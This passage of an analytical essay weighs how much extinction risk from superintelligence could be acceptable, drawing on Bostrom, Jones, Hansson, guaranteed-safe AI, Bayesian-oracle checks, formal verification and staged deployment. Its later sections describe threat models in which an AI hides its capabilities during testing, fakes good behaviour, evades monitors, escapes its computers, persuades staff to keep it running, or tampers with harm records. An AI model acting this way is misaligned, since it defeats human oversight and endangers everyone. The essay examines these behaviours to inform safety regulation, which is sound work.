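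The decision shows that a company's own rule can stop a product even when the company has a strong reason to sell it. OpenAI put the burden of proof on itself, so failing to meet the standard was enough to keep the model unreleased, and nobody had to show that it would cause a disaster. But OpenAI also chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. The standard concerned the model's behavior in tests, so meeting it wouldn't have shown that the chance of catastrophe was below any particular number.

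A company whose model fails can also revise it and test it again. A later pass may reflect real improvement, but repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely, so an outside regulator would want to know how many versions had failed. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a set of tests, and a company submits five equally unsafe versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 41%.

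On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would put the burden of proof on the government, which could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough". Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill before Congress.

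The strictness of such a test would depend on what the government had to prove. If it had to prove that a catastrophe was more likely than not, a model with a 10% chance of killing everyone could still be sold. If it had to prove only a serious risk of catastrophe, a court might accept 10% as enough, if the government could support the figure. The word "imminent" is also a problem, because a system that would need years to gain power might pose no imminent danger on the day of its release. By the time the danger was imminent, a court order might no longer be able to stop it.

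The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose nobody can estimate a new system's chance of causing a catastrophe more precisely than between one in a million and one in five. Russell's rule would keep the system off the market, because the developer couldn't show that the risk is below one in 100 million. Sanders and Casar's proposed agency would also have to approve the system before its release, so a developer who couldn't satisfy the agency would have to wait. Under the leaked bill, the system would be released unless the government persuaded a court that the danger was real.

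The two arrangements also give developers different incentives to research how dangerous their systems are. A company that needs approval has to pay for that research, while one that can sell unless a court stops it may be better off not knowing, because the findings could become the government's evidence. The government would also depend heavily on outside testers, who would not need a licence under the leaked bill.

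## How much risk the benefits could justify

A regulator who makes developers prove that a system is safe enough still has to decide how much risk is too much. One approach is to ask how large a risk the benefits would be worth. Suppose success is worth B, catastrophe costs L, never deploying is worth zero, and *r* is the chance of catastrophe. Deploying is then worth (1 − *r*)B − *r*L, which is better than never deploying when:

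*r* < B/(B + L)

In the earlier example of an AI deployment, B was 10 and L was 100, so the break-even risk was about 9%. If L were a million times B, the break-even risk would be about one in a million.

When the catastrophe is extinction, the formula simplifies. Let F be the value of the future without superintelligence and G its value if deployment succeeds. Success gains G − F and extinction loses F, so the break-even risk is 1 − F/G. This risk depends only on the ratio of the two values, which depends almost entirely on what people choose to count when valuing each future.

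The break-even risk is only an upper limit on acceptable risk, because it compares deploying with never deploying. A developer who can delay deployment to make the system safer may have good reason to do so even when the risk is far below that limit.

### Counting years of life

The case for a high ceiling counts only people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, which they would lose in a catastrophe. If success raised the average to 80 years, they would gain as much as they stood to lose, and the break-even risk would be 50%. Bostrom assumes 1,400 years in his 2026 paper, which would raise the break-even risk to 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. He gets 1,400 years by keeping everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%.

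He doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk, since in most of his models waiting would be better when the danger is that high. He also examines assumptions that lower the ceiling, such as people caring less about years in the distant future. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now, and his formulas give a break-even risk of 44%. If life after success were also twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 72%.

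Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. The 50% case is a coin toss between doubling your remaining life and dying immediately, and Bostrom acknowledges that few people would take that bet. To allow for this, he uses a figure from health economics that values a life 35 times as long at only about 14 times as much. That lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 93%, and in the coin-toss case from 50% to 40%. Some people are far more cautious. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of death to double their remaining life from 40 to 80 years values the second 40 years at only a ninth of the first.

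Bostrom rejects the even more cautious view, which he calls the "full cup", that living much beyond 70 adds little to a life. He argues that old age seems worth less mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

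Average life expectancy also doesn't show how years of life are distributed among people. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and give each survivor 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42. Anyone who would reject that launch needs some principle besides maximizing the average, and that principle may also rule out a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for rapid AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance, but said it might be part of a more plausible view.

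### What extra wealth is worth

Superintelligence could also make people much richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models how much risk that would justify. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from an estimate that Americans value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year people use it, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. That risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, and they should switch it off at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

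As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption, so at some point they should stop using an AI that makes them richer but could cause extinction. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should then use the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk.

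Jones's second model has a one-time risk at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| How fast wealth loses value | AI raises growth to 10% | AI gives unlimited wealth | AI raises growth to 10% and halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ about 1 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

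When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk because wellbeing has an upper bound. On Jones's scale, a year of life for an average American is worth 6 now and could never be worth more than 7. With F at 6 and G at 7, the break-even risk is 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually provide much of that gain anyway, so the break-even risk falls to 7%.

This bound doesn't apply to longer lives. Halving mortality raises the discounted total of future years of life by a third, which would justify a 25% risk even if nobody became any richer. Much of the disagreement over the economic case is therefore about how much superintelligence would improve medicine. Someone who expects it to bring great wealth but few cures should accept a risk of a few percent at most, unless γ is close to 1. Jones finds low values of γ unappealing, because a γ of 1 or below would justify any risk short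 of certain extinction in return for unlimited wealth.

It may be worth spending a great deal to reduce a risk that is already below the ceiling. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) notes that US agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within about ten years, and spending could remove at most half of that risk. The optimal spending is then almost 16% of national income a year. He finds that at least 1% is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. The British test of gross disproportion likewise applies even when a risk is below the upper limit.

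### People who don't exist yet

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people that could be. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, it would hold 10²³ people at a time. In the table, the benefit of success stays at his later figure of 1,360 extra years of life for each person now alive, and only the loss from extinction changes.

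| What extinction destroys | Years lost per person now alive | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| The lives of people now alive | 40 | 97% |
| A million years of eight billion people on Earth | 1 million | 0.14%, or about 1 in 700 |
| One generation of 10²³ people, living 80 years each | 10¹⁵ | About 1 in 700 billion |

The two lower rows assume that humanity would reach this future without superintelligence, and that superintelligence would not improve it. If superintelligence would instead make the whole future twice as good, F/G would be one half and the break-even risk would be 50%, regardless of how many people lived in that future.

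Jones found a similar effect when he gave the future more weight. With γ at 2 and unlimited wealth, the acceptable risk fell from 7% to 3% if AI had no effect on mortality. If AI halved mortality, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer.

A vast future is a stronger reason to delay superintelligence than to give it up forever. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom points out that galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or decades would waste very little of what humanity could achieve. He calculates that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the future lasts a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, and is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. In 2026, when he counted only living people, a one-year delay had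 to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, eight million times as much.

The one-in-a-billion figure holds only if humanity is safe while it waits. In the earlier timing model, a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes made deployment the better choice once the risk from deployment fell to 1%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

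There are several objections to using such large numbers to decide. The most basic is that nobody is harmed by never being born. Bostrom concluded in a 2003 paper that, on this view, extinction would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, unless people now alive might survive to share in the distant future.

The numbers are also speculative, since nobody knows whether people can settle other stars. A defender can reply that even a 1% chance of a future with 10²³ people means 10²¹ expected lives. But by the same reasoning, a one-in-a-trillion improvement in the chance of reaching that future would be worth 100 billion lives, so it would take priority over saving everyone now alive. No risk assessment is reliable enough to detect an improvement that small.

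Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, questions the use of expected values for catastrophes as extreme as a nuclear war. A country that requires seat belts can be confident of saving lives because chance variations average out over its many road accidents each year. They can't average out over a single nuclear war, so the usual argument for maximizing expected value doesn't apply. This objection weakens the case for accepting a 97% risk as much as the case for a tiny limit, because both rely on multiplying a one-time chance of extinction by a number of lives.

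Counting future minds could also make human extinction seem acceptable. In AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion*, Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism (the view that the long-term future matters enormously), says longtermism might involve replacing humanity with a superior "posthuman" species. If happy digital minds count as much as people, an AI that killed everyone and then filled the galaxies with such minds would have produced an enormous benefit. A regulator who wants to prevent that result has to consider who lives in the future as well as how many.

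### Risks that people haven't agreed to

All these calculations allow one person's gain to make up for another person's death. Hansson gives an example in which this seems wrong. One worker can repair a gas leak in a factory but would have a 90% chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the worker means 0.9 expected deaths instead of ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the worker, because placing so much of the danger on one person would be unfair.

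Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk, although other considerations can sometimes override it. Total benefits exceeding total risks can't be enough to override it, since that ignores who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. But if each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, anyone could stop a stranger from driving through their town. Hansson therefore looks at the whole exchange of risks and benefits. I may put you at risk by driving if you may do the same to me and we both gain from the arrangement. He concludes that people may impose a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of each person exposed.

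If this rule were applied to superintelligence by itself, the limit would be the highest risk acceptable to the person with the least to gain relative to what they could lose. Suppose success would add 40 years to every life. Someone with ten years left could accept a risk of up to 80%, while a child with 70 years left could accept only 36%. At a 45% risk, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 44, but the child's would fall from 70 to about 60. Anyone who would never receive the treatments could accept no risk at all, so developers would have to show that the benefits would reach everyone.

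The acceptable risk also falls as people get richer. In Jones's model with γ set to 2, and ignoring ordinary growth, someone who consumes half as much as the average American could accept a 29% risk in return for unlimited wealth, while someone who consumes twice the average could accept only 7%.

An obvious objection to requiring consent is that every technology puts people at risk without their consent. Coal smoke drifts over people who never agreed to breathe it, and no society could function if each of them had a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. He argued that a tradition that forbids stealing even a pin has no principled way to choose a cut-off. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, reports that many philosophers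 accept a right against risk but run into "notorious puzzles" when they try to define it.

If the right allows exceptions for small risks, its supporters also need to set a numerical threshold. Hansson says the most common proposals treat a risk of death below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million as too small to matter, though he doesn't endorse them. Like the NRC's health objectives, these thresholds don't get stricter as more people are exposed.

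The comparison with ordinary technology also has limits. Drivers expose one another to similar dangers, and a town that regrets allowing cars can restrict them later. A company that launches a superintelligence endangers eight billion people, almost none of whom could put the company at a comparable risk, and they might never be able to reverse its decision.

### Whether public buy-in could stand in for consent

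The Statement on Superintelligence requires "strong public buy-in" before anyone lifts its proposed ban. This requirement would partly answer the complaint in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that AI companies are deploying dangerous technology without the people's consent. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly criticizes AI technologists for setting tolerable levels of risk themselves instead of leaving them to democratic deliberation.

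But majority support differs from consent. If 90% of the world agreed to a launch, 800 million people would still face a risk they had refused. Democracies often overrule minorities, but the losers can usually campaign to reverse the decision. Here they might not get the chance. A vote in one country would impose the risk on people everywhere else, and young children and future generations couldn't vote at all. Voters would also need to know what risk they were accepting. People who agreed to a launch because they thought the danger was one in a million would not have consented to a 5% risk.

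Some philosophers replace actual consent with the consent people would give under fair conditions. They imagine people choosing the rules of a society before they know what position they will have in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest expected wellbeing, while John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. Harsanyi's rule leads back to the break-even formula. Rawls's rule ignores probabilities, so it can't be used to determine how small a risk of catastrophe would be small enough. Because philosophers disagree about what people would choose, imagined consent doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

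Requiring broad support still has some value. A government that needed it across countries and age groups would have to publish the estimated risk and explain who would benefit. It would also learn whether people value longer lives and greater wealth as highly as the models assume. Under Hansson's rule, broad support would be evidence that the exchange was fair, but the government would still owe an explanation to those who refused.

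### Where the three views part

Suppose everyone agreed that a launch had a 5% chance of causing extinction. If we simply count the years of life of people now living, launching would be better than never launching if success added just over two years to the average life. In Jones's model with γ at 2, the same launch would be slightly too dangerous if it brought only faster growth, but easily worth the risk if it also halved mortality. Someone who counted future generations equally would wait as long as research reduced the danger faster than other threats added to it. Hansson would ask whether each person exposed to the risk got a fair share of the benefits, which can't be determined from the total benefit.

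Medical research could show how much AI is likely to extend life, and surveys could measure how much risk people would take for longer or richer lives. But experiments can't settle whether people who might never exist count morally, or whether a majority may risk everyone's life.

A regulator unsure which view is right could give weight to several, as Bostrom suggests with his idea of a "moral parliament", but would then have to choose how to combine them. Suppose the regulator gives equal weight to the first two rows of the table on future generations. Averaging the two break-even risks, 97% and 0.14%, gives a limit of about 49%. Averaging the two losses, 40 years and one million years, and then applying the formula gives about 0.3%, because the million-year loss makes up almost all of the average.

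## Whether any threshold could justify an irreversible deployment

A regulator who had settled how to value the future would still need evidence that a particular superintelligence was safe enough to release. One argument concludes that nobody could ever provide it. The argument has four premises:

1. People may approve an act that could irreversibly destroy humanity only if they are justified in believing that its risk is below a very small limit.
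2. The risk they are justified in believing can't be lower than the chance that their assessment is wrong, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is wrong.
3. For superintelligence, that product is above the limit.
4. Trials can't lower the product, because a failed trial is final.

Suppose the limit on the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 100 million for the whole deployment, the figure Stuart Russell proposed for a single year. Suppose also that a developer's safety case has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that such a flaw would lead to catastrophe 1 time in 10. The risk from a flawed safety case is then 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 times the limit, even if the risk estimated in the safety case is zero.

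If the first three premises are true, a regulator should refuse approval today. To conclude that nobody could *ever* justify approval, we also need to know that nothing will bring the product below the limit. The fourth premise rules out trials, but not better theories, additional arguments or mathematical proofs. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, warns that pessimists easily confuse not knowing a solution with there being none. His example is the 1970s fear of overpopulation, which birth control, urbanisation and better food production have mostly removed.

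### Whether the limit should be absolute

An absolute limit on risk can forbid the safest available choice. Suppose an asteroid has a 10% chance of ending humanity, and only a superintelligence could deflect it in time. If releasing the superintelligence carries a 1% risk of ending humanity, a limit of one in 100 million would forbid the release, even though not releasing it would be ten times as dangerous. A rule based on comparing the risks of each option would allow the release.

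Under a comparative rule, the answer depends on who is choosing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American company might therefore think that the alternative to deploying its own system, which has a 5% risk, is a rival's system with a 20% risk. Governments that could enforce a worldwide halt have a better alternative. If a ten-year halt carried a 1% risk and research during it cut the system's risk to 1%, the total would be about 2%, so they should refuse the system with a 5% risk.

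Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed halt would give up useful AI and create some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. They defend the halt by comparing dangers, so someone can support a strict halt without believing in an absolute limit.

The case for keeping the limit absolute is that developers could exploit a comparative rule. Estimates of the danger of waiting can be wrong too, and a company that wants to launch has a reason to exaggerate that danger. A regulator could keep the limit as the default and let a developer exceed it only after showing, with equally strong evidence, that every alternative is more dangerous. This exception weakens the argument's conclusion, because a bad enough alternative could then justify a large risk. But the asteroid example favours deployment unusually strongly. People have other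 ways to reduce the danger of war, engineered diseases or a rival's AI, and a developer would have to show that these would fail.

### Whether many independent arguments could suffice

The second premise follows from the formula for assessment error, in which the product is one part of the total risk and no other part can offset it. Critics can still deny that the product has to stay large. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method makes every safety question hopeless because any argument might be flawed. They reply that more independent arguments can reduce the doubt until it is small enough for the stakes.

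With the earlier figures, four independent arguments would reduce the risk to one in a billion, which meets the limit, but only if no single mistake is likely to invalidate all four. If such a mistake leads to catastrophe one time in ten, the developer has to show that the chance of making it is below one in 10 million.

For superintelligence, the four arguments might be that training gave the system good goals, that monitors would notice if it hadn't, that the system can't leave its computers, and that staff could switch it off. If the system is much more capable than its developers realise, and hid this during testing, it could have faked good behaviour, and it might also evade the monitors, escape its computers and persuade staff to leave it running. The developer would have to be 99.99999% sure that the system isn't hiding such capabilities, but the system may have fooled the tests that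 would normally provide that assurance.

Arguments are more likely to be independent if they rest on different kinds of evidence. A physical limit on how much data can leave a building, for example, doesn't depend on anyone understanding the system's goals. This is one reason some researchers want to base safety on mathematics and physics rather than on tests of behaviour.

### "Guaranteed safe" AI

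*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems that come with a mathematical safety guarantee. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces either a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper bound on the chance that it doesn't.

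One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification could be that it never makes any sequence on a list of dangerous ones. The world model would describe the machine's electronics and chemistry, and the verifier would prove that no order could make it assemble a listed sequence. They consider this relatively easy. Writing a specification for a system that gives general advice is much harder, because whether advice is harmful can depend on facts about almost anything.

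The guarantee is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a system with a proof of safety over *n* steps will actually be safe with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million and *n* is one million, this is only 37%. At one step per second, a million steps take less than 12 days. To guarantee a risk below one in 100 million over those 12 days, ε would have to be below one in 100 trillion. The true risk might be much lower, since many errors in the model would be harmless, but the proof doesn't establish that.

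Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that an AI could reliably carry out a complicated plan against humanity only if the world were fairly predictable, in which case people should be able to model it too. But the AI would need to predict the results of only the plan it chose, while a safety proof has to cover every plan available to it. The AI might also understand the world much better than any model that people could check.

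They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. That is a good reason to prefer a proof to an informal argument, but it doesn't make a false assumption unlikely enough to meet the limit.

### Checking each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating the danger of each action just before an AI takes it, and blocking any action that is too risky. The paper compares the method to a committee of wise people who each have a different theory of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee rejects every action that its most pessimistic member considers too dangerous, any action it allows has an acceptable risk under the correct theory.

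To stop absurd theories from blocking everything, the method counts only theories that are plausible given the evidence. Suppose there are three:

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance that the action does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
| B | 9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| C | 1% | 1 in 5 |

The weighted average risk is about 0.2%. The cautious estimate is 20% if theory C counts as plausible and 0.1% if it doesn't, so it depends heavily on the cut-off for plausibility.

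Bengio and colleagues prove that the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true risk with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This requires the correct theory to be among the candidates and the cut-off to be below δ times the correct theory's probability before any evidence came in. If that starting probability was one in 1,000, bringing δ down to one in 100 million requires a cut-off below one in 100 billion. The system would then have to consider theories with almost no support, some of which would probably make nearly any action look dangerous.

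An experiment in the paper shows the same trade-off. A simulated agent played 10,000 games, repeatedly choosing among ten options in each, and a game "exploded" if a reward was too large. With a very low cut-off, the method blocked almost every move, so games rarely exploded but the agent earned little. Games often exploded when the cut-off was high.

A risk limit on each action also has to account for how many actions the system takes. If a billion actions each carried a one in 100 million risk, we would expect about ten catastrophes. The system might also look for mistakes in the risk estimate, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. They also discuss how an AI might tamper with the records of harm that the method learns from, and suggest that a system could try to avoid this by counting tampering as a harm.

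### What the proofs for 123 libraries cover

Formal proofs about ordinary software have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of reusable code. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 small test programs built from these libraries will each finish without a crash or memory error on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.

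Engineers had tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The number of possible inputs below 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them. The proofs cover every possible input without inferring anything from a sample, so the rule of three doesn't limit them as it limits testing. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report.

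The proofs run to about 180 million lines, far more than anyone could read. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof checker can be just a few hundred lines long. This lets people trust a proof they can't follow, even one written by an AI they don't trust, provided they understand exactly what it proves.

The specification determines what a proof establishes. OpenNET reports that software automatically converted the existing fuzz tests into specifications, so the proofs establish what those tests checked. A library that unpacks compressed files could return the wrong contents every time and still never crash. Claude proved a stronger property of one compression program in the Linux operating system, that it follows the published standard. Even that proof does not rule out misuse, such as a thief using the program to compress stolen files.

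The proofs also assume a mathematical model of the RISC-V chip and the Linux system that the programs run on. If a real chip behaves differently, the proof is still valid, but the program may crash. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. In a Rowhammer attack, for instance, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits in the next row change. A model that treats memory as perfectly reliable leaves this out, and no proof based on that model can reveal the omission, so someone has to test real chips.

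A false assumption can make a false conclusion provable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe an AI that had to translate into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The AI's translation made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the wrong answer became provable. A safety proof could fail in the same way if it assumed, say, that an operator checks every action and can't be deceived.

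AI might also write the models and specifications, but so far it does this less reliably than it writes proofs. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of real software. The descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching what the software did.

For a superintelligence, the model would have to include people, governments and any technology the system might invent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research goal, and says that models based on the laws of physics "remain challenging to construct". Developers could train an AI to learn the world model instead, but *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that someone then has to check the learned model against reality. Checking its predictions of a superintelligence's effects on the world would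 eventually require observing those effects, and the fourth premise rules out that trial.

There may also be a limit in principle to what can be verified. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed, sound proof system will fail to certify some cases, however much computing power is available, because those cases contain more information than the system can handle. Developers don't need to certify every safe system, though, and could choose one that is simple enough to verify.

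Formal guarantees are most promising when they restrict what the AI can do. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that interacts only with a proof checker and adds to a library of theorems. The developer would mainly have to prove that the AI's computer can't send out anything else, which is a claim about one machine rather than the whole world. That could greatly reduce the risk, but the regulator would be approving an AI confined to proving theorems, not a superintelligence that acts freely.

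### Staging the deployment

A failed trial is final if the system is at full strength and free to act. Developers could start with much less and expand the system's freedom gradually, while they can still take it back. The stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the system may do | How people could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write proofs on an isolated computer | Switch it off and delete it |
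| 2 | Answer questions from a few trained staff | Switch it off, though staff will remember the answers |
| 3 | Do tasks for a few companies, with a person approving each action | Undo the actions and return to older methods |
| 4 | Act without approval in many industries | Replace it everywhere, if it doesn't resist |
| 5 | Run essential services and design its successors | Perhaps no way |

Developers would need to write the stopping rules before each stage begins and let someone else enforce them. For example, any attempt to evade controls could end the stage. Permission could expire unless a regulator renews it, so that inaction leads to a shutdown. To check that a stage is still reversible, operators could switch the system off for a week every few months and see whether its users cope. A regulator could also require a minimum record, such as 300,000 reviewed actions without a serious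 violation. By the rule of three, that record would support an upper bound of one serious violation per 100,000 actions, as long as later actions resemble the earlier ones.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system is unsafe, and each of the first four stages has a 60% chance of exposing an unsafe system. Only 2.6% of unsafe systems would get through all four, so a system that passed would have about a 0.13% chance of being unsafe. Now suppose that a tenth of unsafe systems deliberately behave well until nobody can stop them. The chance rises to about 0.6%, and adding more stages of the same kind can't bring it below about 0.5%. Staging would still remove most of the risk in this example, but the remaining risk would be far higher than one in 100 million.

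The developers also have to recognise the last reversible stage before they leave it. A successful shutdown shows that people could switch the system off when it wasn't resisting. It may not show that they could do so a month later, when more companies depend on the system, or that no copy is running elsewhere. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a stage everyone considers reversible is not, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe in that case. The risk from that stage is 1 in 100,000, which is 1,000 times the limit of 1 in 100 million. So every stage that might be irreversible has to meet the limit.

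The knowledge behind an AI system may become impossible to withdraw before the system itself does. Nielsen argues that AI systems consist mostly of ideas, and that other people will use the ideas behind a safe system to build less safe ones. Even if a developer deleted every copy of its system, rivals would still know that the method worked. On this view, the last chance to turn back might be the decision to publish a result, long before any customer uses the system.

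A cautious regulator could treat a stage as irreversible until operators had shown how they would reverse it even if the system resisted. This rule would probably stop the process around the third stage. People would still get many of the benefits at that stage, including new proofs, medical research and advice. When a developer asked to go further, the regulator would have to weigh the risk of the irreversible step against only its additional benefits, which might be much smaller than the total benefits of superintelligence.

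### Whether the argument proves too much

If the four premises also forbid things that are clearly acceptable, at least one premise must be wrong. The Large Hadron Collider is a good test because its critics feared it would destroy the Earth, which would have been irreversible.

Suppose the collider's safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, and the limit on the risk of disaster was one in 100 million. If a flaw would have led to disaster one time in 1,000, the product of the two probabilities is one in 10 million, and the limit would have stopped the project. If a flaw would have led to disaster one time in a million, the product is one in 10 billion, which is within the limit. So the third premise, that the product exceeds the limit, may be false for the collider even if it is true for superintelligence.

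The main reason to assign a very low probability to a collider disaster is the long record of harmless cosmic-ray collisions, which is reassuring even if physicists are wrong about parts of the theory. A disaster would also have required physics that nobody had observed. No comparable record exists for superintelligence, and the feared mechanism is more familiar. Dalrymple and colleagues cite experiments in which existing AI systems followed their instructions literally instead of doing what their designers intended. Someone who thinks one in 1,000 was the right probability for the collider can still accept the argument, but should also say that CERN ought to have waited for better evidence.

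A new vaccine is different because it doesn't have to be given to everyone at once. Suppose 30,000 people receive it in a trial. If it kills one person in 3,000, we would expect ten deaths, and the researchers would stop. If it kills one in 100,000, there is about a 74% chance that the trial would miss the danger. The first million doses would then kill about ten people, and regulators could withdraw the vaccine. The fourth premise is therefore false, because regulators can reverse the decision to use the vaccine even though they can't reverse the deaths.

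Now suppose the vaccine is a live virus designed to spread from person to person. Nobody could recall it, it would infect people who had refused it, and a trial on 100 people could spread it worldwide. The argument would apply to this vaccine almost as strongly as to superintelligence.

| | Large Hadron Collider | Ordinary vaccine | Self-spreading vaccine | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
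| Could one failure harm everyone? | Yes, if the critics were right | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Has something similar happened many times? | Yes, in space | Yes, with other vaccines | Partly, with natural viruses | No |
| Can people stop a trial before most of the harm? | No | Yes | Perhaps not | Not after losing control |
| Can it get around safeguards? | No | No | Only by evolving | Yes, deliberately |

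The argument is therefore strongest where a failure could reach everyone, there is no record of comparable cases, and nobody can stop a trial in time. It doesn't forbid new technology in general. Superintelligence has all three features and might also work against its safeguards.

### What would count as a sufficient showing

People who favor a numerical limit, as Russell does, would accept a deployment if evidence showed that the total risk, including the risk from flaws in the assessment, was below that limit. If the limit were one in 100 million, a developer could just meet it by showing a one in 10,000 chance that the assessment is flawed and a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second figure would be very hard to defend for a system that acts freely. It would be easier to defend for a tightly confined system, because physical barriers might hold even if the developer had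 misjudged the system's goals.

Scher and colleagues would wait until researchers have solved the critical problems of alignment. They point out that nobody can say with certainty why an AI made a particular choice, or how it would act in conditions unlike its training. An adequate theory would need to explain both. Researchers could test it by predicting how new but weaker systems will behave, including how they fail, before anyone runs them.

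A better theory can greatly reduce failures. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. But 0.4% is still 400,000 times a limit of one in 100 million, and engineers could also learn from the bridges that fell. Someone who waits for a solved theory of alignment therefore still has to decide how sure they need to be that the theory is right.

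People who weigh expected benefits would reject the very small limit in the first premise. They would want to estimate the current risk, how fast research is reducing it, and the dangers and deaths that come with waiting, and would approve deployment once further delay did more harm than good. In the timing models described earlier, that point came at a risk of between 1% and 19%, depending on how dangerous waiting was and whether ordinary deaths counted. They would value a proof or a staged trial if it lowered the risk quickly enough to justify the time it took.

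Nielsen objects to relying on a single "probability of doom". He thinks the phrase is misleading because the outcome depends on choices people can still make, and he has heard AI company employees use it as if their own choices made no difference. He also thinks it is a mistake to expect a bulletproof argument for or against the danger. By his reasoning, proving that one system is safe would not be enough, because other people could copy its methods and leave out the safeguards. A developer would also have to explain who could stop those people, and how to do so without the all-seeing surveillance he fears this would require. A regulator who agreed with him would have to judge a plan for the whole world rather than one system, and would still need a standard for deciding whether the plan was good enough.
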